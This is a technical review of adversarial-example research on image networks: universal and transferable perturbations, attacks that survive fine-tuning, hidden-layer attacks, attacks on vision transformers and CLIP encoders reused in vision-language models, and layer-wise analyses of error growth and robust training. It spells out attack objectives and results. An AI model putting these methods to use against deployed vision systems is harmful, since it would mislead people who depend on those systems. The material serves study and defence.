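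Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, chose one hidden layer and looked for the perturbation that disturbs it most across many images. For a small perturbation, the change in the layer's output is approximately J(x)δ. The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix that gives the effect of each pixel value on each of the layer's outputs. The attack solves

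maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ) δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖∞ = 10

where the sum runs over 64 images, pixel values range from 0 to 255, and q is 10 in most tests. A large q makes the biggest changes in the layer count most. The solution is the leading singular vector of the 64 stacked Jacobians, generalised to these norms.

The stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store for one layer of VGG-19. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided this with the power method, which only needs products with the matrix and can use the network's ordinary gradient calculations. Starting from any δ, it repeats

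δ ← 10 · sign( Σⱼ J(xⱼ)ᵀ ψ(J(xⱼ) δ) ), with ψ(z) = sign(z) · |z|^(q−1)

Each round computes how the perturbation changes the layer's outputs and gives more weight to the outputs that change most. It then maps these weighted changes back to the pixels and takes the sign of the result, much as FGSM takes the sign of a loss gradient.

These were the fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

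| Layer attacked | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| End of second stage | 52% | 60% |
| Third stage, first convolution | 39% | 33% |
| Third stage, second convolution | 50% | 50% |
| Third stage, third convolution | 50% | 52% |

For ResNet50, the perturbation from the first convolutional layer fooled the network on 44% of images, and those from three later layers each fooled it on 34% or 35%. Perturbations from earlier layers had the highest fooling rates in each network, but the rates did not fall steadily with depth, and the comparison covers only four layers per network. Within a network, a larger disturbance of the attacked layer did not mean a higher fooling rate.

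With q near 5, the fooling rate for VGG-19 rose to about 63%. The method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed roughly 3,000 images to reach about 60%, while Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 56% with only 16. Their perturbation for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%. The perturbation computed for ResNet50 itself fooled that network less often. The VGG-19 perturbation looks like a dense pattern of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that such patterns transfer because all these networks begin by detecting edges. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adapts the idea to perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged.

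### A perturbation that survives fine-tuning

Many developers download a network pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own task. An attacker can download the same network without knowing who will use it or for what. Ban and Dong (2022) asked in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* whether one perturbation computed on the public network would still work on the fine-tuned versions.

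They first measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of each layer in two ResNets and a vision transformer. The change was smallest in the lowest layers and tended to grow with depth. A perturbation that exploits the last layers may therefore stop working once those layers have changed, while one that exploits the first layer meets nearly the same weights after fine-tuning. Their low-level layer lifting attack solves

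maximise average over x of ‖h₁(x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

where h₁ is the output of the first layer, the average runs over ImageNet images, and 0.05 is about 13/255. The loss does not compare the features with their clean values. It simply makes the first layer's activations as large as possible, which can bury the ones that carry information about the object.

One variant adds the second layer to the loss. Another, which did best on average, also applies the perturbation to images of pure Gaussian noise, with brightness and contrast drawn at random each time. Downstream photographs can differ from ImageNet in both respects, and the noise is meant to keep the perturbation from overfitting to ImageNet.

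Ban and Dong fine-tuned each network on ten tasks, including recognising car models, pets, food, birds, textures and house numbers. The ResNets had learned from unlabelled images with SimCLRv2, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. The transformer had learned by filling in hidden patches. These are the average error rates under attack, in per cent:

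| Attack on the pre-trained network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction | 48.3 | 42.6 | 27.0 |
| Singular vectors | 58.2 | 46.6 | 22.6 |
| Fast Feature Fool, best of three versions | 53.0 | 48.6 | 77.7 |
| Universal perturbation with momentum | 69.3 | 59.3 | 67.0 |
| Lifting the first layer | 71.2 | 66.9 | 94.0 |
| Lifting the first layer, with noise images | 77.8 | 72.2 | 95.3 |

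The error rates include images that the networks would have misclassified without an attack, so they somewhat overstate the effect of every attack. Dispersion reduction may look weaker here than it is, because it was designed for one image at a time.

Error rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On ResNet-101, the best attack produced an error rate of over 90% for cars, pets, aircraft and birds, but only 11.4% for house numbers and 14.6% for CIFAR-10. On ResNet-50, the rates for house numbers and CIFAR-10 were 95.3% and 55.0%. Stable first-layer weights alone cannot explain why these two tasks were nearly immune on ResNet-101 but badly affected on ResNet-50.

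Longer fine-tuning made one network more vulnerable to attack. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the network had 95.4% accuracy on clean images and 55.0% on attacked ones after five passes through the training data. By the nineteenth pass, clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, but accuracy under attack had dropped to 29.0%.

Ban and Dong explain their results by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that an attack computes for two different images. It was 0.61 for their attack on ResNet-101 and close to zero for attacks on the class scores. If the gradients barely depend on the image, a perturbation computed on ImageNet should work on images from another dataset. This explanation is plausible for their attack, but it does not account for how the other attacks ranked. The momentum attack had the lowest alignment, 0.0008, yet came second to theirs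 on downstream tasks.

Not all later attacks on pre-trained networks target low layers. AdvEncoder, from *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), changes the fine texture of the image and outperformed Ban and Dong's attack overall across six pre-trained encoders. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) tests a defence applied during fine-tuning against both attacks, among others.

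### Attaching classifiers to hidden layers

Hidden features can also help an attacker who has full access to a defended network and only wants to change its label. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, freeze the network and attach a small classifier to each of its blocks. The classifier averages each feature map over the whole image and computes class scores from these averages. After training the classifiers on ordinary images, the attacker chooses one of them and attacks a mixture of its scores, z_h, and the network's own scores, z_o:

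z = β · z_h/m_h + (1 − β) · z_o/m_o

Here m is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The attack raises the cross-entropy loss of z. Dividing by the margin makes the correct class always lead by exactly 1, so the loss cannot round to zero when the network is very confident. The attack tries several values of β for each image and drops the hidden classifier from the mixture once that classifier is wrong. It uses the attached classifiers only to find the perturbation, which counts as a success only if the original network misclassifies the perturbed image.

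Yu and colleagues tested 20 published defences on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of about 8/255, and their attack gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every one. Four examples show how much the benefit varied:

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
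| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

Against TRADES, using hidden features improved the attack by a tenth of a point. The last three defences look strong under PGD, but AutoAttack, which does not use hidden layers, had already exposed most of their weakness. Part of LAFEAT's practical advantage is speed, since this version needs at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. LAFEAT also combines several improvements. Yu and colleagues tested every combination of four of them, and adding hidden features always helped the most.

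Defending the hidden classifiers barely improved robustness. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained two similar networks, one with classifiers attached to its blocks. That network was four percentage points more accurate on clean images, but its accuracy under the full attack was 41.3%, only 0.2 points higher than the other network's.

### Vision transformers and vision-language encoders

A transformer has the same basic structure in every block, so an attacker can sometimes use its hidden blocks without training new classifiers. In 2021 Muzammal Naseer and colleagues passed the class token, the vector from which a transformer computes its label, from each block to the network's final classifier. Attacking all these predictions together made the perturbations transfer better. Their method, like the feature disruptive attack, uses the whole depth of the network.

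More recent attacks target the attention mechanism, as in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025). An attention block computes a query, a key and a value for each patch. The queries and keys determine how much each patch draws on the others, and the values are the content passed between them. V-Attack (2025), cited in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), targets the values, on the view that they keep the content of different patches better separated.

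Many of these attacks target CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. Developers of vision-language models often reuse CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into input for a language model, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on the public encoder and try it on the larger system, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) does. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu et al., 2025) studies the transfer of attacks from the original CLIP to versions adapted for particular tasks, including ones that make a prediction for every part of an image.

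An attack can also change the apparent reasons for CLIP's prediction without changing the predicted class. The attack in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) does this by altering the map of how well each image patch matches a text description. It transferred only moderately from a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches to a larger one with 14-pixel patches, where the overlap between the top-ranked patches before and after the attack was 0.63 (1 would mean no change).

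Attention, values and patch-to-text maps all come after the patch embedding, the transformer's counterpart to a first convolutional layer. Ban and Dong's error rate of 95.3% is still the best evidence that a transformer's lowest layers are a useful target.

### Which depth to attack

White-box attacks on a single network usually work best when they target late layers. Yu and colleagues found that the most useful hidden classifier was generally the one on the second-to-last block, although for one defence it was the sixth from the end. Huang and colleagues compared seven depths in ResNet18 and found that, with the momentum attack, targeting the last of the seven reduced the accuracy of ResNet18 itself the most, to 2.3%.

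The fifth of the seven layers was best for transfer to other networks. Attacking it left ResNet18 at 11.3%, so the attacker gave up some success on the surrogate to gain success on other networks. Similarly, in DenseNet121, a layer before the best one for attacking DenseNet121 itself worked better for transfer. This is probably because the last layers differ more between networks than the middle ones do. In Inception-v3, Huang and colleagues used the fifth convolution, which comes before the network's main blocks. The third of HED's five side outputs was usually the best single target for transfer to classifiers. These targets range from fairly early to fairly late, but none is the first layer.

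An attacker who does not know the target network can estimate a good layer to attack from the surrogate alone. Huang and colleagues attacked each layer of the surrogate in turn and measured the ratio of the disturbance this caused at every layer to that caused by the original attack. They then chose the deepest layer at which this ratio still peaked, which was the best or close to the best layer for transfer.

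Ban and Dong found that attacks on the lowest of five blocks transferred best to the ten downstream tasks, and that success fell as they attacked deeper blocks. On ImageNet, the pre-training data, attacks on the middle blocks worked best. Their first-layer perturbation for ResNet-101 succeeded only 37.4% of the time there, compared with 94.6% for the momentum attack on the class scores. The first layer was therefore a good target for transfer because fine-tuning had left it almost unchanged, even though disturbing it was a relatively poor way to fool the original network.

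The advantage of targeting the first layer may not extend to attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. The feature disruptive attack targeted every layer of Inception-v3 and still ruined the captions of a system built on a version of that network fine-tuned for two million steps.

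## How a small error grows from layer to layer

Attacks that change each pixel by only a few brightness levels can overwhelm the features in a network's last layers. A single filter adds up many small pixel changes, and each later layer can enlarge the error it receives. Calculating this growth shows how much damage is possible, but it does not by itself explain why early layers would matter more than later ones.

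### One filter

If an attacker can change each pixel by at most epsilon, they can shift a linear filter's output by at most epsilon times the sum of the filter's absolute weights. They reach this limit by changing every pixel by the full epsilon, with the same sign as the weight applied to it.

A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights. If each weight has magnitude 0.1 and epsilon is 8/255, the largest possible change in the filter's output is 27 × 0.1 × 8/255, or 0.085. If the pixel changes have random signs, the typical change in output is √27 × 0.1 × 8/255, or 0.016. An attacker who chooses the signs can thus cause a change √27, or about 5, times as large as the typical random one. For a filter with 147 equal-sized weights, the number in each first-layer filter of ResNet-50, the ratio is about 12.

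Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity is enough to produce adversarial images, against the view that they come from extreme nonlinearity. For n weights of average size m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift a linear classifier's output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels. A purely linear classifier should therefore be easy to fool. When they perturbed images with an ε of 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, their linear classifier's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier tolerates more random noise than adversarial noise, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

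The same calculation explains why training on random noise helps so little. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random changes of ±epsilon still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, while one trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

Assuming that the worst case for every filter occurs at once greatly exaggerates the danger. Goodfellow and colleagues in effect made this assumption when they penalised the sum of absolute weights in the first layer. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the error on the training images above 5%. Adversarial training with an epsilon of 0.25 did not cause this problem.

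### From one layer to the next

Let h_k be the output of layer k and J_k its Jacobian with respect to the output of the layer before. For a small perturbation,

h_k(x + δ) − h_k(x) ≈ J_k · J_{k−1} · … · J_1 · δ

Each Jacobian stretches errors in some directions and shrinks them in others. Its largest singular value is the most it can stretch any error, measured by the ℓ2 norm. The Lipschitz constant L_k extends this to perturbations of any size: it is the largest factor by which layer k can increase the distance between two inputs. Multiplying these constants gives an upper bound for the whole network of K layers:

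‖h_K(x + δ) − h_K(x)‖ ≤ L_1 · L_2 · … · L_K · ‖δ‖

If every layer has a gain of 1.3, an error can grow by a factor of 1.3¹⁶, or about 67, over 16 layers. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) explains that when the error is defined as the largest change to any value, a layer's gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The single-filter calculation above is a special case of this rule, with a sum of 2.7.

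Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated an ℓ2 bound for each layer of AlexNet. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Multiplied together, they give a bound of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial images exist, although a small enough one rules them out. The product is still the standard bound, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, derives it in the same way.

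Upper bounds on how much a network can amplify a small error are extremely loose in practice. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) obtained a bound of 2,510 for the convolutional layers of a trained copy of AlexNet. The highest amplification they computed for very small perturbations around 500 photographs was 1.44. For GoogLeNet, which has many more layers, the bound was about 10 trillion.

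One reason for the gap is that the bound assumes the error leaving each layer points in the next layer's most sensitive direction, and the earlier layer may be unable to produce such an error. For example, suppose one layer triples errors in feature A and halves errors in feature B, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a gain of 3, so the bound is 9, but an error in either feature grows only by a factor of 1.5.

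AlexNet was vulnerable despite its low gain. When Zou and colleagues moved each image in the direction of its highest local gain, a change of roughly 1% of the image's size was enough to fool the network. Whether an error does harm therefore depends on how it compares with the features it disturbs.

### Measuring the error against the signal

If a layer multiplies everything by 1.3, the error grows, but so do the clean features, and the next layer is no worse off. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, therefore divide the error by the size of the clean output. They call the result the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

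PSR_k = ‖h_k(x + δ) − h_k(x)‖ / ‖h_k(x)‖

Suppose the norm of the error is 3% of the norm of the clean output in the first layer. If the error grows by a factor of 1.3 in each of the next 16 layers and the clean output by a factor of 1.1, this ratio reaches about 43%. If both grow by a factor of 1.3, it stays at 3%. Using the ratio also removes most of the effect of layer size, since a layer with more units has larger norms for both the error and the clean output.

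A related correction, dividing the Lipschitz bound by the margin of the correct class, helps when comparing stages of training. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked the bound of an AlexNet during training on CIFAR-10. The bound kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but the bound divided by the margin fell.

The ratio can mislead because a large constant value shared by all units makes the signal look strong, even if that value carries no information about the image. The ratio also ignores direction, so an error that later layers would discard counts as much as one that changes the label. Comparisons between networks need care because, as *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) notes, changing the architecture or training method tends to change the scale of all the features.

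Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, arrived at the same ratio while investigating why a defence had failed. They had trained a denoiser, a network that removes perturbations from an image before it reaches an Inception-v3 classifier. On images attacked at epsilon 16/255, it reduced the distance to the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left more than twice that distance, 0.0360, yet raised accuracy to 36.7%.

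Liao and colleagues then measured the ratio at each layer, averaged over 30 images. The error left by the better denoiser was small in the pixels but grew steadily through the network, an effect they called error amplification. At the top layer it was almost as large as the error from an image with no denoising, and much larger than the error from Gaussian noise.

To solve this, they trained the denoiser to restore the clean image's class scores instead of its pixels. The error at the top of the network fell close to the level for Gaussian noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images differed more from the clean ones in their pixels than the attacked images had. The size of a pixel error is therefore a poor guide to its effect. The attacks did not take the denoiser into account, so the 69.2% accuracy is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive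 attack.

### Why the bound does not single out early layers

The possible growth of an error is the product of the layers' gains, so halving any layer's gain has the same effect. In the 16-layer example, it reduces the possible growth from 67 to 33, whether the layer is the first, the tenth or the last. This holds even though an error that enters early passes through more layers, because an attacker who can change only pixels has to send every error through all of them.

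The individual gains are also partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, an engineer can divide the first layer's weights and biases by ten and multiply the second layer's weights by ten. The network still computes the same function, but the first layer's gain is ten times smaller and the second layer's is ten times larger. The first layer's gain also depends on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues gave AlexNet's first layer a bound of 2.75, while Zou and colleagues gave it 0.26. The first layer's bound was the lowest in both lists, so the bounds are no reason to single out that layer as the source of the error's growth.

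The product alone gives no reason to single out the early layers. One possible reason is that errors can switch ReLU units on or off, which the product leaves out. A ReLU unit passes on an error only while its input is positive. If a unit's clean input is −0.05 and the attacker raises it by 0.085, the input becomes 0.035 and the unit sends the next layer a signal that was absent before. This changes the layer's Jacobian, and the altered output can switch more units in later layers. An error in the first layer can therefore cause switching throughout the network, while an error that first appears just before the class scores cannot.

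*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* gives examples of feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 attacked at epsilon 16/255, which are active in places that showed little activity for the clean image. Yu and colleagues attacked one intermediate layer through a classifier they had attached to it, and the features differed more and more from their clean values in deeper layers. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) calculated upper bounds on the gain around particular images. These bounds rose with the size of the perturbation, as expected if larger perturbations can activate more units. None of this evidence separates the effect of units switching from ordinary growth of the error.

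Lost information is another possible explanation. If an early layer gives the same output for two images, no later layer can distinguish them. So if an attacker can alter a dog image and a cat image to have identical features, any classifier built on those features will misclassify at least one of them. A method by Bhagoji and colleagues measures this vulnerability as the smallest change to a pair of images that makes their features identical.

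This measure is of limited use for real early layers, because they usually output more values than they take in. ResNet-50's first convolution turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 outputs, and 200,704 remain even after pooling. Wang and Cullina (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* that the method treats any one-to-one mapping as perfectly robust, since later layers could in principle undo it. It therefore attributes lost robustness only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. Wang and Cullina get more informative results by randomly projecting the features to fewer dimensions.

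Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, proved a limit on what later layers can repair. Let I be the information that the features share with the image after the worst permitted attack, measured in bits. If all classes are equally common, any classifier that uses those features has

error rate under attack ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂(number of classes)

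With ten classes and one bit left, the error rate is at least 40%, however good the later layers are. This lower bound drops to zero once I reaches about 2.3 bits, and an early feature map normally holds far more information about an image than that. The theorem therefore applies to features that an attack has almost destroyed, which is unusual in early layers.

Even when early layers don't destroy information, they can pass on errors that later layers have to separate from the signal. A perturbation shaped like a faint edge produces the same early response as a real faint edge, so later layers can tell them apart only by using the surrounding context, which training may never teach them to do. Conversely, *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that robust early layers can guarantee a robust network, provided they are sufficiently connected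 to the rest. Whether real networks meet that condition has to be tested empirically.

### ReLU and normalisation

A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. To measure how much this matters, Zou and colleagues took a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs and divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between the photographs. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet. Because the paired photographs were unrelated, these ratios show the general damping effect rather than the response to an attack.

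The perturbation-to-signal ratio can nevertheless jump at a ReLU. Suppose two units have clean values −5 and 0.1, and the attack adds 0.1 to the second. The error is 2% of the signal. The ReLU sets the −5 to zero, so the same error is now 100% of the remaining signal.

Batch normalisation can have a similar effect. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean μ from each channel, divides by a fixed standard deviation σ and multiplies by a learned factor γ, so its gain is γ/σ. With μ = 5, σ = 0.2 and γ = 1, a clean value of 5.2 becomes 1, and an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5. The error therefore grows from about 2% of the clean value to 50%, mostly because the subtraction removes the constant 5, which was not part of the useful signal. Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, trained these layers differently from the rest of the network and concluded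 that they affect robustness disproportionately.

Divisive normalisation behaves differently because its divisor grows with the activity in the image. Szegedy and colleagues give a formula for its maximum gain, which is about 0.6 with AlexNet's constants.

### Pooling

Suppose 16 neighbouring values each carry an error of 0.1 with a random sign. Average pooling reduces the typical error to 0.025, while max pooling keeps only the largest value, with its error. An attacker who gives all 16 errors the same sign shifts the output by 0.1 under either kind of pooling, so the advantage of averaging depends on how well the attacker can align the errors.

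Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, analysed the pooling step just before the classifier. For a map of height H and width W, whose errors are independent, average zero and lie between a and b, they showed that average pooling satisfies

P(|pooled error| ≥ γ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2HWγ² / (b − a)²)

A larger map therefore makes a large pooled error less likely, while their bound for max pooling gets worse as the map grows. The assumptions describe random noise, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real feature maps rarely have independent errors. They tested the prediction under attack by adversarially training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different strides in its four stages. These are the robust accuracies under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

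| Strides | Final map | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 2 × 2 | 49.05% | 47.30% |
| 1-2-2-2 (standard) | 4 × 4 | 53.50% | 53.29% |
| 1-1-2-2 | 8 × 8 | 55.37% | 52.87% |
| 1-1-1-2 | 16 × 16 | 54.96% | 50.17% |

Average pooling benefits from larger maps, up to a point. The 8 × 8 version also outperformed the standard network under AutoAttack (51.24% versus 49.71%).

Which downsampling step was removed also mattered. Removing the stride from any one of the second, third or fourth stages gives an 8 × 8 final map. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack was 57.1% for the second stage, 56.5% for the third and 55.7% for the fourth, which matches the standard network. Early downsampling therefore seems to do slightly more harm than late downsampling. Xu and colleagues attribute this ranking to better learning on small images and expect that it could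 reverse on large ones.

### Downsampling and aliasing

Downsampling can also turn a fine pattern into a coarser one, an effect called aliasing. Suppose an attacker changes a row of pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels. These stripes average to zero, so they are invisible from a distance, but a layer that keeps every second value retains +8 and +8, which is a uniform brightening. This happens because a grid can represent only patterns with frequencies below half its sampling rate (the sampling theorem), and finer patterns reappear as coarser ones. Averaging each pair of pixels before downsampling would have reduced the stripes to zero.

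In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) built an adversarial attack by hand on a toy system that measures horizontal brightness changes and then downsamples. At epsilon 16/255, a fine, hard-to-see pattern changed the output completely. The attacker uses the pixels that survive downsampling to control the output and the discarded ones to hide the change.

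Aliasing could plausibly explain why the early layers in particular are weak, since ResNet-50 downsamples twice before its first main block. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, max pooling and ReLUs can also cause aliasing, because both create detail too fine for the grid to represent. Batch normalisation and convolutions with a stride of one cannot cause aliasing.

They tested depth directly by dividing VGG-11 and ResNet-50 into five blocks and reducing aliasing in the first block, then the first two, and so on. Against weak attacks, each additional block helped less, and robustness always peaked with four blocks or fewer. They relied on FGSM and 20-step PGD, arguing that gradient masking is not a concern in a fully differentiable network. That is too optimistic, because a differentiable network's loss can still round to zero.

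Measurements of trained networks point the same way. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*, found significantly less aliasing in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. A related paper by the same researchers, *Aliasing and Adversarial Robust Generalization of CNNs* (2022), reports that aliasing increases sharply during robust overfitting. These are correlations, but together with the experiments that reduce aliasing they make it likely that aliasing contributes to the problem. Designers have responded with alternatives such as the pooling layer that Grabinski and Keuper (2023) propose in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*

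### Skip connections and attention

ResNets add each block's input to its output, so a block that computes F turns h into h + F(h). Its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of F. If F has a gain of 0.3, the block's gain can be as high as 1.3. Over the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a gain of 1.3 per block gives the 67-fold growth in the earlier example. Without the skip connection, the same F would shrink the error to less than a third, but it would shrink the signal too. The skip connection also passes the error on unchanged, so a block can remove an error only if F produces its exact opposite. It is unclear how far these effects cancel in the perturbation-to-signal ratio, because experiments that isolate the skip connection are hard to find.

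An attention block computes a weighted average of the values from all patches. This can damp errors in the values, as in average pooling. Errors in the queries and keys are more dangerous because they change the weights. Raising one patch's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to every other patch by e, or about 2.7. Each score is a product of two features, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the features, and no single Lipschitz constant covers every input.

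Xu and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With average pooling, reducing the patch width from 8 pixels to 4 raised robust accuracy from 34.15% to 36.12%, and enlarging the input image instead raised it to 37.45%. They interpret this as better resistance to perturbations, but clean accuracy also rose, from 66.97% to 72.69% and 73.16% respectively. Robust accuracy was about 50% to 51% of clean accuracy in all three versions, so the changes made the transformer better at recognising images but not noticeably better at suppressing errors.

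## Which layers must be retrained to make a network robust

Calculations of error growth do not single out the early layers, so researchers have turned to experiments. They train some layers of a network adversarially and the others only on clean images, which is called natural training, and then attack the network. On small images, the first few layers have a large effect on robustness, but its size depends heavily on how the other layers are trained. On larger images, the later layers matter more.

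### Retraining a network in blocks

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided two VGG and two ResNet networks into six modules each, split where the network downsamples. They trained a whole network either naturally or adversarially. Then they chose a boundary between modules, reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights, and retrained those modules with the other training method while keeping the rest frozen.

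Siddiqui and Breuel found that on CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules of a naturally trained network made it much more robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. Conversely, naturally retraining only the first two modules of a robust network removed its robustness and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. They also tried every combination of modules in ResNet-18, and the median robust accuracy dropped whenever the early modules had no adversarial training.

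They then moved the boundary through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain, but no single layer accounted for most of the robustness. Robustness increased over about seven layers and then levelled off.

Later modules became more important on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide. Siddiqui and Breuel attribute this to the size of the objects, which only units with large receptive fields can cover. On the full ImageNet, where they tested only ResNet-50, the second, third and fourth of its four main stages also played a dominant part. They suggest that the early modules have too few weights to provide robustness on such a large dataset. However, the dataset is not the only difference, because the ImageNet networks were also trained with a faster form of adversarial training that uses a single attack step.

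Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that retraining only the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this fairly well, but their ImageNet results do not show that retraining the early layers is sufficient.

Weaker evidence comes from a test in which Siddiqui and Breuel reset one layer of a trained ResNet-50 to random weights without retraining anything. Resetting an early layer of a naturally trained network tended to raise its accuracy under attack, which they took as a sign that the early layers cause the vulnerability. But resetting a layer usually greatly reduces clean accuracy. On a ten-class dataset, random guessing scores about 10% under attack, while an intact naturally trained network scores close to zero, so part of the apparent gain may come from guessing.

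The second test compared feature vectors from clean and attacked images using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map. In a naturally trained ResNet-50, the two sets of vectors already differed after the first stage and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they largely coincided. But t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but not the distances between them, so a small shift in the same direction for every image can look like a wide separation on the map.

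### One layer at a time

Bakiskan and colleagues ran a finer version of the experiment on CIFAR-10 and published the accuracies for almost every possible boundary between early and late layers. Each run has a four-character code, with the first two characters describing the early layers and the last two the late layers. A and N stand for adversarial and natural training, and 1 and 2 for the first and second round of training. In an A1N2 run, for example, they trained the whole network adversarially, froze the early layers, reset the late ones, and trained those naturally. Resetting layers can change a network even if the type of training stays the same, so they also ran controls such as A1A2.

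Their ResNet has an initial convolution, four stages with four main convolutions each, and a final classification layer. These are its results under 100-step PGD at epsilon 8/255:

| Boundary between early and late layers | Loss, robust early layers (A1N2) | Accuracy, robust early layers (A1N2) | Accuracy, natural early layers (N1A2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 38.1 | 0.0% | 48.4% |
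| After the initial convolution | 36.1 | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| After stage 1 | 19.8 | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| After stage 2 | 10.7 | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| After stage 3 | 6.8 | 29.3% | did not learn |
| After stage 4 | 2.3 | 45.1% | did not learn |
| After the final layer | 1.6 | 48.4% | 0.0% |

In the A1N2 runs, the loss falls steeply at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve. This is the main reason Bakiskan and colleagues give for considering the early layers more important. Accuracy, however, stays near zero when only about the first quarter of the network is robust. They prefer the loss because it also falls when the network becomes less confident in a wrong answer.

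This drop in loss is real, but it does not stop an attack. Halving every class score would cut a loss of 38 to about 19 without changing any predictions. The first stage adds 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, the second 11, the third 17 and the fourth 16. The early layers look less important by this measure, though they have far fewer weights. In a ResNet of this design, the initial convolution and the first stage contain little more than 1% of the weights, and the fourth stage contains about three quarters.

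In the N1A2 runs, robust late layers only partly made up for natural early ones. With a natural first stage, the network reached 43.1%, about five points below the fully robust network. With two natural stages, it reached 17.5%. Once the frozen part included the second convolution of stage 3, the remaining layers could not learn and the network guessed at random. The VGG network reached this point sooner, after four of its 13 convolutions. Bakiskan and colleagues think that by then the perturbation has grown so much that the later layers have nothing consistent to learn from.

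Early layers can also adapt to naturally trained late layers. Bakiskan and colleagues froze the naturally trained later layers and adversarially retrained the stages before them. Robust accuracy was 29.8% when they retrained the first two stages and 45.8% when they retrained the first three. This comes close to what Siddiqui and Breuel meant by "sufficient", though three of four stages is a broad definition of "early".

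The answer for the first convolution depends heavily on the experimental procedure. Retraining only this layer naturally in an otherwise frozen robust network reduces robust accuracy from 48.4% to 14.1%. If the layer is natural and frozen while all the others are trained adversarially, the network reaches 47.6%. A natural first layer therefore lowers robust accuracy by about 34 points when the other layers cannot adapt, but by only about one point when they can. Making only this layer robust in an otherwise frozen natural network gives a robust accuracy of just 0.4%.

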